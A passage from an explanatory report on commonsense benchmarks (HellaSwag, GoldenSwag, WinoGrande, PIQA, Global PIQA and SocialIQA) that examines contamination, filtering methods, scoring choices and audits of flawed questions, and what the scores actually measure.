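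The Llama 3 paper also estimated how much contamination raised the score by subtracting accuracy on the uncontaminated questions from accuracy on the whole set, which gave 14.8 points for the model with 8 billion parameters. Memorization may not explain all of that gap, because the contaminated and uncontaminated questions may also differ in difficulty. The ActivityNet questions are harder for the models that Chizhov and colleagues tested. If few ActivityNet captions appeared in Meta's training data, the uncontaminated group would contain a larger share of these questions, and the model would score lower on it for that reason alone.

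Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) developed the method that Meta used in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. They found a significant effect on HellaSwag for all seven models they tested, but they describe such comparisons as correlational. They also suggest that log-likelihood scoring blurs what counts as contamination, because any common phrase in the right ending can raise its probability, even if the model learned the phrase from an unrelated page. They are unsure whether such overlaps are real contamination or a limit of the scoring method.

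### What the score still measures

HellaSwag still deserves some trust, mainly because its official answers are mostly right. Claude judged the intended ending to be the best one in 96.3% of the questions. The true figure may be lower, because Chizhov and colleagues told Claude which ending was officially correct, which may have biased its judgments. But if the intended ending is usually the best, a model that understands the text will usually choose it, even when the wrong endings are poor.

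The context also raised every model's score, by about 15 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 18 for SmolLM2 and 22 for OLMo 2 32B. Among the eight models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, those with higher total scores generally gained more from it. So stronger models score higher partly because they use the context better and partly because they are better at recognizing which endings are normal English.

A model that gives coherent text a higher probability than broken text has learned something that any local assistant needs, and a developer comparing two partly trained models may care about that ability. But the label "common sense" is misleading, since a model can improve its HellaSwag score without getting any better at working out what happens next.

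Nonsensical wrong endings are also partly intentional, because Zellers and colleagues wanted endings that people would find absurd but BERT would not classify as wrong. An ending that is absurd only in its context makes a good question, because the model has to use the context to reject it. "He eats on a ladder" is absurd after a man has been talking about shaving but not after he has climbed a tree to pick apples. Endings that are absurd in any context are the harmful ones, and the 85% figure does not separate the two kinds.

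As with BoolQ's passages, a developer can measure a model more fairly by scoring it with and without the context and reporting both results.

### GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset

Chizhov and colleagues also released GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag with the worst questions removed. They filtered the 10,042 validation questions in stages:

| Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Claude refused to process them for ethical reasons | 10,036 |
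| The context was nonsensical or ungrammatical | 5,972 |
| The right ending was nonsensical or ungrammatical | 5,781 |
| A wrong ending had language errors | 3,806 |
| Claude preferred a different ending | 3,717 |
| All the endings were implausible | 3,694 |
| Several endings were equally good | 3,111 |
| The endings differed too much in length | 2,601 |
| At least seven of the ten models chose correctly without the context | 1,525 |

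Only 15% of the questions passed the filter, and 98.2% of those came from WikiHow. GoldenSwag therefore has almost none of the ActivityNet questions, which describe everyday events on video. Deleting the context had lowered scores more on those questions than on the WikiHow ones, so the filter removed almost all of the part of HellaSwag where context mattered most.

The small models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while the 32-billion-parameter models scored higher. Without the context, the small models scored below 25%. That low score is weaker evidence of a clean test than it appears, because the last filter removed questions that the same ten models had answered without the context. Testing models that weren't used in the filtering would be a more independent check.

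The length filter may also have created a new bias. Chizhov and colleagues removed every question in which the endings differed in length by more than 30%. Where the difference was between 15% and 30%, they removed the question only if the right ending was the longest, so the longest ending is always wrong in the questions that remain in that range. A small model that favours long endings loses points on these questions, which may explain part of the drop in scores.

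Nonsensical wrong endings were the most common problem in the audit, but the filters targeted them only if they also contained language errors or if all the endings were implausible. Some probably remain, although the last filter will have caught many of the obvious ones.

GoldenSwag's small size also makes its scores less precise. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2.3 points either way, compared with 0.9 points on the full validation set. Developers have started to use it in other languages. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests for Finnish, includes 1,000 GoldenSwag questions translated by machine and corrected by hand. It offers each question in continuation and letter-choice formats, with five prompts for each, so that developers can see how much the wording changes the score.

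## WinoGrande: working out what a word refers to

A WinoGrande question is a sentence or two with a gap, and the model chooses which of two people or things in the text fills it. Unlike HellaSwag's endings, the two candidates are usually single words, such as "trophy" and "suitcase", so neither can be better written than the other.

### The trophy and the suitcase

WinoGrande imitates a test that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Levesque named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences, called twins, that differ in only a word or two:

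- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in the "large" sentence and the suitcase in the "small" sentence. A person needs to know how objects fit into containers to work this out, but hardly notices using that knowledge.

The twins were meant to stop programs from scoring well by using shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun closest to the pronoun picks the suitcase both times, so it is right about "small" and wrong about "large". Any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both twins, so it gets one right and scores 50%.

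A program could still use the changed word as a shortcut, so Levesque ruled out pairs in which that word is associated with one candidate. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racecar that passes a school bus because it is going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could answer by counting how often the words occur together.

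Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour, and researchers usually test on a set of only 273 sentences. Trichelair and colleagues found that word association was enough to answer 37 of them, including one about a tree that crashes through a roof, where "repaired" is more closely associated with "roof" than with "tree".

### Writing 77,000 questions

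By 2019, fine-tuned models were scoring about 90% on versions of the original test. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the models were exploiting artefacts, and built a much larger set, WinoGrande, to find out.

Crowdworkers earned 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences. To avoid repeating themselves, they had to use a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article in both twins. The sentences had to be 15 to 30 words long, and the twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs involve two people of the same gender and others involve two objects. In one pair, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them has less (or more) time to get ready for school.

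The workers wrote about 77,000 questions in 38,000 pairs, and three other workers checked each question. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept a question if most of the three chose the intended answer, they agreed that one candidate was clearly more plausible, and the words next to the pronoun did not give the answer away. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

### How AfLite works

Checking questions one at a time can't reveal patterns that only show up across thousands of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore wrote AfLite, an algorithm that deletes questions whose answers are too predictable. It has the same purpose as HellaSwag's adversarial filtering, but it removes whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. It works as follows:

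1. The researchers fine-tune RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, check it on another 1,000 and throw these 6,000 away. About 47,000 remain.
2. They run each remaining question through this model once and save its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. They train 64 linear classifiers on the embeddings. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses an answer from the total. Each one trains on a different random set of 10,000 questions and predicts the answers to all the others.
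4. They give each question a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
5. They delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
6. They go back to step 3 with the questions that are left, and stop when a round finds fewer than 500 to delete or fewer than 10,000 questions remain.

For a question $e$, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(e) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } e}{\text{all predictions for } e}$$

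In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers are not trained on a typical question. If 41 of them answer it correctly, its score is 0.82 and AfLite can delete it, but if only 30 do, its score is 0.60 and it stays. The method takes little compute because the large model runs only once per question and only the small classifiers are retrained each round.

AfLite detected patterns that counting words would not reveal. In one deleted pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores some blocks because it finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. The positive word refers to the thing the monkey loves and the negative word to the thing it ignores, so a model can answer by matching sentiment.

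Sakaguchi and colleagues also compared the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first candidate with those of questions whose answer was the second, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence started at 2.53. Deleting questions by a word-association measure reduced it to 2.42, and AfLite reduced it to 0.12.

The final set has 12,282 questions: 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. The researchers kept the test answers private, so most developers report the score on the development questions. The researchers also released about 31,000 of the deleted questions as extra training data.

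RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test set after training on all the questions, including the deleted ones, but only at chance after training on the 9,248 left after filtering. The size of the training set doesn't explain the gap, because RoBERTa reached 74.7% after training on a sample of 10,234 questions from the full training data. Either the remaining questions are too hard to learn from, or the predictable ones that were deleted teach patterns that still work on the filtered test.

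The AfLite filter removes questions that linear classifiers can answer from RoBERTa's embeddings, but Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to Square One* that this does not show the remaining questions are free of artefacts. A newer model may find others.

### Twins without their partners

AfLite filtered each question separately, so it often deleted one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues write that about a third of the filtered questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Elazar and colleagues found that only 568 of the 1,267 development questions have a twin, so 55% lack one. Because these two separate counts agree so closely, the true share is almost certainly over half.

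Without its twin, a question no longer has the schema's protection against simple shortcuts. For example, a model that always picks the nearest noun can score above 50% on such questions. Elazar and colleagues tested whether this matters with a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. It scored 78.3% on the whole development set but 71.5% on the questions with twins, which implies about 84% on those without. The questions that lost their twins are easier for this model, possibly because they contain artefacts.

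Elazar and colleagues also proposed scoring by pair, giving a point only if the model gets both twins right. Random guessing then scores 25%. RoBERTa's score fell from 71.5% to 58.5%. These scores imply that RoBERTa gave both twins the same answer in about 26% of the pairs.

Models without any training on WinoGrande did far worse. Elazar and colleagues replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between the twins, and had six BERT-type models choose between the two options, such as "large" and "small". RoBERTa's large version was right on 54.9% of the sentences, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. But it got both twins right in only 12.5% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing, because it mostly chose the same word for both. None of the six models beat 25%. These models are older and of a different type from today's small language models, but the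 result suggests that a score of 55% may mean very little.

### Partial scoring

WinoGrande is usually scored with partial scoring, which compares how probable the words after the gap are with each candidate in place. Trinh and Le (2018) introduced this method for the original schemas in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*. The alternative, full scoring, measures the probability of the whole sentence.

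If the words of the sentence are $w_1$ to $w_n$ and the candidate $c$ replaces word $k$, the two scores are:

- Full: $P(w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, c, w_{k+1}, \dots, w_n)$
- Partial: $P(w_{k+1}, \dots, w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, c)$

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large", the words before the gap are the same for both candidates, so they can't affect the choice. The full score here leaves them out, and the table gives invented probabilities for the rest of the sentence.

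| Last word | Candidate | Probability of the candidate | Probability of "is too" | Probability of the last word | Partial score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | trophy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |
| large | suitcase | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.0036 |
| small | trophy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| small | suitcase | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.042 | 0.0126 |

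Partial scoring correctly picks the trophy for "large" and the suitcase for "small". Full scoring picks the suitcase both times because it also counts the probability of the word in the gap. In this example the model assigns "suitcase" three times the probability of "trophy" there, before it has reached the word that decides the answer.

Trinh and Le saw this in real sentences. When full scoring chose the wrong answer and partial scoring chose the right one, the error came mainly from the probability the model gave to the word in the gap. On the 273 original sentences, their word-level model scored 56.4% with partial scoring and 53.8% with full scoring. Full scoring did better on a smaller set of 60 pronoun questions, which they attributed to the set's size.

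Partial scoring measures a candidate only indirectly, by how well the rest of the sentence follows from it. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can conflate understanding a reference with preferring a natural-sounding continuation.

### Clues in the options and the sentence

WinoGrande does much better than HellaSwag on the question-removed test. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* reports that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 58.9% with the question, 49.8% without it, and 49.0% when "Lorem ipsum" text replaced it. The last two scores are about the 50% expected by chance, so the model could not pick out the right answers from the options alone. The right answers are also split almost evenly, with 628 in the first position and 639 in the second.

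The 58.9% is surprisingly low, however, given that Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.2% on WinoGrande by continuation in the OLMES tests. Gemma probably scored lower because the audit scored the candidates themselves instead of the words after the gap. The result is therefore good evidence about the options but a poor estimate of Gemma's ability.

A stricter check is to give the model only part of the sentence. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on just the words around the gap, such as "because the ___ is too large", and the models scored 52.5% and 52.1% on the development set. With 1,267 questions, the sampling error is about plus or minus 2.7 points, so neither model clearly beat guessing. Elazar and colleagues instead deleted both candidates from the sentence. Guessing would get both twins right in 25% of pairs, and RoBERTa did so in 31% of the WinoGrande pairs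 and 40% of the original Winograd pairs. By this measure, WinoGrande still has some artefacts, but fewer than the original hand-written test.

The wording of the sentences is a bigger problem. In the same audit that tested Gemma 3, a small language model found grammatical errors or typos in 39% of WinoGrande's sentences, compared with 35% of HellaSwag's contexts and 20% of PIQA's questions. WinoGrande's share was the highest among the four benchmarks it checked. These are one model's judgements, but mistakes would be unsurprising because crowdworkers wrote the sentences under tight rules. WinoGrande's mistakes appear only in the sentence, not the options, so they make the questions harder without pointing to an answer.

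Some questions are faulty in other ways. Kocijan and colleagues describe one in which a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other was square, and the model must decide which, though the sentence already states the answer. In another, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the model can tell which of them had terrible nerves by associating "nerves" with "anxiety".

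Gevers and colleagues found 82 development questions (6.5%) that broke the rules for a schema, for example because of grammatical errors or because word association gave the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues measured human accuracy at 94%, using the majority vote of three workers.

### The same questions, reworded

A model that understands who or what a sentence is about should still do so when the sentence is reworded. Gevers and colleagues tested this with WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande's development set in which the gap always comes at the end. An invented example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the object that is too large is the ___."

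Five large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, wrote candidate versions of each sentence. The researchers chose the best version by hand and corrected 433 of the chosen versions. They dropped the 82 faulty questions and left 22 doubtful ones out of their experiments. Three annotators then checked a sample of 100 new sentences for grammar and gap position, and all three accepted 85.

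All 18 tested models scored lower on the reworded questions. The table shows seven of them, all released between 2022 and 2024.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 54% | 53% | 1 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69% | 58% | 11 |
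| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% | 68% | 6 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 78% | 70% | 8 |

Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the reasoning ability of language models. The drop in scores on WinoWhat is real, but it has at least two possible causes, because they changed the scoring as well as the wording. No words follow the gap in WinoWhat, so they scored the candidates themselves. This lets a model's general preference for one of the two words affect the result, which partial scoring prevents. Gu and colleagues compared continuations with letters and found that changing the format can lower scores by this much even when the sentences stay the same. Gevers and colleagues think their method captures the ability better, and say this could explain the drop.

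A rise in the WinoGrande score may also have little to do with the ability that WinoWhat measures. Pythia's score rose from 54% to 63% on WinoGrande as the model grew from 1 to 12 billion parameters, but stayed at 52% or 53% on WinoWhat. A developer who saw only the WinoGrande scores would conclude that larger Pythia models are better at working out references. Gevers and Daelemans later tested whether a revised version of WinoGrande predicts results on other language tasks better than the original.

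Memorisation probably explains little of the drop. Gevers and colleagues searched the Pile, which Pythia trained on, and found none of the development questions. They found 22 (1.7%) in RedPajama, an open collection that stands in for the training data of the first LLaMA models. All 22 came from academic papers that quoted the benchmark. The LLaMA models did not do significantly better on those questions, but with so few, only a very large effect would be detectable.

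More than half of the original Winograd sentences appear in RedPajama, and rewording a sample of 100 cut Llama 2 7B's score from 86% to 54%. A high score on the original sentences is therefore much weaker evidence than the same score on WinoGrande.

### High scores and common sense

Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that RoBERTa would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people on WinoGrande, but a system called UNICORN soon reached 91.2%. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), which introduces a translation of the test, describes the original as easier for large language models than expected.

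Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the original challenge, argue that models solved these tests without acquiring common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve such pronouns because people seem to use it. Language models instead learned to do the task well from huge amounts of text, while still giving nonsensical answers elsewhere. Models that chose the right candidate often couldn't pick the right explanation for it. Fine-tuning makes success on the task even weaker evidence of common sense, since a model may learn facts about large and small objects that it can use only for this kind of question.

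Their claim that models lacked common sense is based on systems from 2022 and earlier, and models have improved enormously since then. Kocijan and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiments of Elazar and colleagues covered fine-tuned systems, not the later models that did well without fine-tuning. Their argument about what a test can prove still holds. A few hundred or a few thousand short sentences cover only a small part of everyday knowledge, and a correct choice between two nouns doesn't show how the model made it.

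They also point out that schemas cover only some of the ways people use pronouns. A schema must mention both candidates in its text, but the sentence "I went to the hospital but they sent me home" never says who "they" are. A local assistant has to handle both kinds of reference in a user's messages.

WinoGrande still has advantages over HellaSwag as a test for small models. Its options contain no clues from length or style, few of its questions have leaked into the training collections that researchers have searched, and a model can't do well without using the sentence. Elazar and colleagues recommend using it for evaluation and not for training, which is how most developers of small models now use it. Many of those models score only a little above 50%. Pair scoring would be especially informative for them because it can separate weak understanding from a habit of giving both twins the same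 answer. The development set has 284 complete pairs, so the margin of error on a pair score is up to about six points either way.

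## PIQA and SocialIQA: physical and social common sense

A PIQA question gives a practical goal and two proposed ways to reach it, and the model chooses the one that works. A SocialIQA question describes a small event and asks about the people involved, for example what someone will want to do next. It has three possible answers. People wrote the wrong answers in both benchmarks, whereas a language model wrote HellaSwag's. Both benchmarks also rely on nearly everyone choosing the same answer, which is more likely for questions about objects than for questions about feelings.

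### A goal, a solution and a trick

People rarely write down that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, because everyone knows it. In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) suspected that models trained only on text would therefore miss a lot of physical common sense.

At first they asked crowdworkers to think up tasks and tools on their own. The workers kept returning to forks, knives, hammers and drills, and seldom thought of objects like shower curtains or sidewalk chalk. The researchers then gave each worker a link to a project on instructables.com, a website where people post instructions for making and repairing things. The worker looked at the project for ideas and wrote three short texts:

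1. A goal, which had to make sense without the project.
2. A solution, meaning what the worker would tell someone who wanted to reach the goal.
3. A "trick", meaning a similar answer that sounds reasonable but would lead to a mistake.

The instructions warned against obvious tricks, such as replacing cooking oil with motor oil. Other workers then answered the questions, and the researchers dropped any with low agreement. This removed some correct questions that needed expert knowledge, such as woodworking terms.

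In one PIQA question, the goal is to separate egg whites from the yolk with a water bottle. Both solutions press the bottle against the yolk. In the right one, the person squeezes the bottle first and then releases it, and the suction lifts the yolk. In the wrong one, the person keeps pushing. The reader has to know that a squeezed bottle sucks things in only when it springs back.

Because the same worker wrote the solution and the trick, the two are usually very similar. About 60% of the pairs differ by only one or two words, and solutions and tricks both average 21.3 words. Bisk and colleagues then ran AfLite, a filter also used for WinoGrande, to remove questions that a classifier could answer from style. The final set has over 16,000 training questions, about 2,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing.

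Some PIQA questions aren't about physics. One asks how to make sure that all the clocks in a house are right. The first solution has one person watch a solar clock and shout the time to another, and the second is to buy digital clocks. Both would work, but the second is much less trouble.

### What early models found hard

Human accuracy on the validation questions was 94.9%, measured by majority vote, as in HellaSwag. The voters were workers who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying test. Bisk and colleagues also found that some of the models' answers marked wrong were correct, though they needed a web search to confirm this.

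After fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 77.1% on the test questions, OpenAI's first GPT model 69.2% and BERT-Large 66.8%. BERT beat GPT on most other benchmarks at the time. It probably came last here because the researchers' filter used BERT-Large and so removed the questions that were easiest for it. As with HellaSwag, passing the filter is much weaker evidence that a question is hard for newer models.

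The near-identical pairs let the researchers measure RoBERTa's accuracy on particular words. When the only difference between two solutions was that one had "spoon" where the other had a different word, RoBERTa was right about 90% of the time. Accuracy was 75% for "water" and 66% for "freeze". Bisk and colleagues suggest that water is harder because people use it in so many ways, while few other utensils can replace a spoon.

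RoBERTa scored close to chance when the solutions differed by "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". For instance, it got a question about removing strawberry stems wrong. The right solution is to push a straw through the strawberry from the bottom, and the wrong one is to push it from the top. Both sentences are equally natural English, so choosing between them requires predicting what the straw would do.

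### Choosing a solution without the goal

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* tests PIQA with the goal removed. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 86.4% with the goal, 77.1% without it, and 71.4% when "Lorem ipsum" text replaced it.

Gemma chose the same solution with and without the goal in 81.3% of the questions. Since there are only two options, these figures are enough to work out what happened in every 100 questions:

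- It was right both times in 72.
- It was right only with the goal in 14.
- It was right only without the goal in 5.
- It was wrong both times in 9.

Gemma therefore kept about three-quarters of its margin over random guessing when it was given the solutions without the goal. It kept almost the same share on HellaSwag, where its accuracy fell from 79.2% to 64.6%.

This is less damaging for PIQA than for HellaSwag, because many of PIQA's wrong solutions would fail whatever the goal was. In a question about making an outdoor pillow, the choices are to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a tin can. Nobody can inflate a tin can, so a model that rejects that solution without seeing the goal may well be using physical knowledge. The same is true of the egg question, because continuing to push a bottle doesn't create suction. Some solutions also repeat the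 goal. For example, both answers to a question about muffin pans mention protecting the nonstick finish, so deleting the goal removes almost no information.

But a model could also reject the tin can because "blow into a tin can" is an unusual phrase. Two findings suggest that wording explains part of PIQA's scores. In the same audit, a small language model flagged language errors in 34% of the wrong solutions and 13% of the right ones. The workers may have written the wrong solutions less carefully, although the model may also have mistaken physically odd words for typing errors. RoBERTa also scored near chance on pairs like the strawberry question, where both solutions read equally well.

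Neither finding shows how much of Gemma's 77.1% comes from wording and how much from physics. A version of PIQA with paired questions, like the twins in the Winograd schemas, could separate the two. Suppose the two solutions are to leave a block of ice in a metal pan in the sun and to wrap it in towels in a cool box. One question asks how to melt the ice quickly, and its twin asks how to keep it from melting. Each solution is right for one goal, so a model that ignores the goal scores 50% however much it knows about ice or English.

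The audit also replaced the right solution with "none of the above", leaving the trick as the only other option. Gemma chose "none of the above" in only 8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and the trick in the rest. So a model that can choose the better of two solutions can't necessarily recognise a bad one on its own, as an assistant would need to if a user described a plan that wouldn't work. The result may exaggerate the weakness, because "none of the above" is an awkward answer to a practical goal.

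All these results come from one model, larger than those developers put on phones. A smaller model might depend more on wording, or might be worse at using both kinds of clue.

### Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (2025) is a new set of questions in the style of PIQA, first published in October 2025. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote it, mostly in their own languages, and it covers 141 language varieties. It comes in two parts:

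- The non-parallel part has 100 questions in each of 136 varieties, with two options per question. The researchers wrote these separately for each language, and about 60% of them involve local food, customs or other culturally specific knowledge.
- The parallel part has 103 questions in 131 varieties, with four options per question. Two English speakers wrote these to depend as little as possible on culture. The organisers translated them by machine, and native speakers corrected the translations.

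For the non-parallel part, the organisers asked contributors to make the two solutions as similar as possible and to avoid absurd wrong answers. They then dropped questions that looked trivial. Where they had enough questions left, they also removed pairs that differed by more than about 25 letters in length. Few contributors used language models to draft questions, and those who did had to discard most of the drafts. One group kept 14.6% and another 22.0%.

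Translation also caused problems. The organisers dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. They also removed two questions from the Ekpeye version because that language has no words for north, south, east and west.

The PIQA audit also covered the 100 English questions in the non-parallel part. The table gives Gemma 3's scores on both sets and the share of texts in which the checking model found language errors.

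| | PIQA | Global PIQA, English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the goal | 86% | 85% |
| Accuracy without the goal | 77% | 80% |
| Accuracy with "Lorem ipsum" in place of the goal | 71% | 70% |
| Errors in the goal | 20% | 3% |
| Errors in the right solution | 13% | 12% |
| Errors in the wrong solution | 34% | 15% |

Global PIQA largely fixes the language errors, and wrong solutions now have only slightly more of them than right ones. But Gemma still chose the right solution about 80% of the time without the goal, so the main problem remains. This also suggests that typing errors didn't give away most of PIQA's answers. The five-point drop from deleting the goal is very uncertain because there were only 100 questions. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 4.

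PIQA is only in English, so Global PIQA is more useful for testing models in other languages. In a later version of the paper, the best open-weight model was the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. On the parallel part, it averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of Sub-Saharan Africa. Even the best of all the models tested, including commercial ones, scored only 33% in Ekpeye, where guessing gives 25%.

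The sample size still limits these comparisons. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error on one language's 100 questions is about seven points either way. Only the parallel part supports a direct comparison between languages, because the questions in the non-parallel part differ in difficulty across languages.

### How SocialIQA's makers wrote the questions

SocialIQA starts from ATOMIC, a large graph of everyday events and their likely causes and effects. One entry links paying for someone else's purchase to being generous, and others cover what a person needed beforehand or will want afterwards. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *SOCIAL IQA*, turned these entries into 37,588 multiple-choice questions in five steps:

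1. A crowdworker rewrote an ATOMIC event as an ordinary sentence. "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" became "Alex spilled food all over the floor."
2. Another worker added some detail to the sentence and received an automatically generated question about it, such as "What will Alex want to do next?" The worker wrote two right answers and two wrong ones.
3. Other workers saw the same situation with a different question and wrote two right answers to that question. These became extra wrong answers to the original one.
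4. A program picked one right answer at random and added the two wrong answers that followed least from it.
5. Workers answered the finished questions, three people for each training question and a further five for each validation and test question. The researchers kept a question only if a majority agreed on the answer.

They also ran a classifier over the validation and test questions and removed the ones that it found easy.

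In the published version of the spilled-food question, Alex has just made a huge mess on the floor, and the options are to taste the food, mop up or run around in the mess. The right answer is to mop up.

### Question-switching

The third step, which Sap and colleagues called question-switching, is meant to avoid the telltale style of invented wrong answers. It uses right answers to another question as the wrong answers, so they should sound as natural as the correct one.

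For the spilled food, the other question was what Alex needed to do before this. Workers' answers included having slippery hands and getting ready to eat. Both fit the story, but neither is something Alex will want to do next. A model that only picks the answer most closely related to spilled food has no good way to rule them out, because that requires recognizing that the question is about what happens afterwards.

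To check whether this worked, the researchers compared the emotional tone of the answers using a dictionary that rates words for qualities such as pleasantness. The question-switched answers were much closer in tone to the right answers than the invented wrong answers were.

They also deleted parts of the input and fine-tuned BERT-Large on what remained, with these results on the validation set:

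| What BERT-Large received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Situation, question and options | 66.0% |
| Question and options | 52.7% |
| Situation and options | 52.1% |
| Options only | 45.5% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

Deleting only the question lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 points, as expected if some of the wrong answers are right answers to other questions. But BERT still scored 12 points above chance when it was given only the options, probably because some of the invented wrong answers, such as wanting to run around in a mess, are unlikely in almost any situation. As with the tin can in PIQA, rejecting that option takes some knowledge of people but no understanding of the situation.

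The MobileLLM model with 345 million parameters scored 44.7% on SocialIQA with the situation and question included, slightly below BERT's 45.5% without them. The comparison isn't exact, because BERT had trained on thousands of SocialIQA questions and MobileLLM had not. But a score in the mid-40s is weak evidence that a model understands social situations.

People scored 87% on a sample of 900 SocialIQA validation questions and 84% on 900 test questions. These scores are well below the 95% people reached on PIQA and HellaSwag, even though the researchers had already removed questions without a majority answer.

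### Mixing up people and times

Early models' mistakes show what good SocialIQA questions can measure. In one question, Alex beats Aubrey, who is older and stronger, at arm wrestling. BERT answered that Alex would feel ashamed, which is how Aubrey might feel. In another, a guest is checking into a hotel, and BERT answered that the guest would next want to arrive at the hotel.

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) found the same confusion in GPT-3. The largest version scored only 55%, even with up to 35 worked examples of the same question type. It did 5 to 15 points better on questions about the main person in the story than on questions about anyone else. In one question, Aubrey babysat Tracy's children to earn extra money, and GPT-3 answered that Tracy, rather than Aubrey, would want to save up for a vacation.

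These errors matter because a local assistant that reads messages and drafts replies has to keep track of who did what to whom. GPT-3 is very old now, and its 55% result doesn't show how often current small models make such errors.

### Flawed questions and a filtered version

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) dismisses SocialIQA as noisy, with "very ambiguous answers". Later audits put numbers on the problem. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, had two researchers read all 1,954 validation questions under the supervision of a third. They found flaws in 576 of them, or 29.5%, and sorted these into three groups:

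- 361 questions had flaws of meaning. Some assigned an action to the wrong person or confused the order of events, and others were so vague that several answers were equally plausible.
- 130 had answers that didn't fit how people normally behave, or were awkward in the situation.
- 85 had flaws of form, such as duplicate questions, repeated options or broken grammar.

An earlier, smaller check gave a similar result. According to Mousavi and colleagues, Palta and colleagues (2024) found problems in over 22% of 250 questions from SocialIQA and another commonsense test. People rated how plausible each option was on its own, and the official answer was not always rated the most plausible. People were also less likely to agree on the right answer when the top two options had similar ratings.

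Mousavi and colleagues removed the 576 flawed questions and scored five models on the remaining 1,378. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and may be off by about three points because the published scores are rounded.

| Model | All 1,954 questions | 1,378 clean questions | 576 flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71% | 79% | 52% |
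| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% |

Every model scored 7 to 12 points higher on the clean questions. The flaws lowered the strongest models' scores most. o1 had the best score on the clean questions but did no better than Llama on the flawed ones, so it trailed GPT-4 on the full set. The gaps between the three weaker models hardly changed.

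These figures also give a rough ceiling for the original test. A model that answered every clean question and half of the flawed ones correctly would score about 85%, close to the 87% people scored and the 83% the best fine-tuned model scored in 2022. Two models that both score above 80% on SocialIQA may therefore differ mainly in how often they match doubtful answers.

The clean scores may be too high because the researchers used the models' own answers to help find flawed questions. If this made them more likely to flag questions that the models got wrong, the scores on the remaining questions would rise for that reason alone. The researchers also describe o1's 92% as better than human accuracy, but the human figure of 87% comes from the original questions, and people would probably score higher on the clean ones.

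Mousavi and colleagues then had GPT-4o reword each clean question in five ways. All five models' scores changed noticeably from one wording to another, and the researchers concluded that the models depend on particular phrases instead of reasoning. This conclusion is a bit stronger than the evidence supports, because they checked only 15% of the reworded questions by hand, and some of the others may have changed meaning, which would change the right answer.

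The filtered set is still large enough for practical use, with a margin of error of about two points either way, almost the same as for the full set. But switching to it may not change a developer's decisions, because Gevers and Daelemans found that models rank in much the same order on the filtered SocialIQA and a paraphrased PIQA as on the originals.

### Does each question have one right answer?

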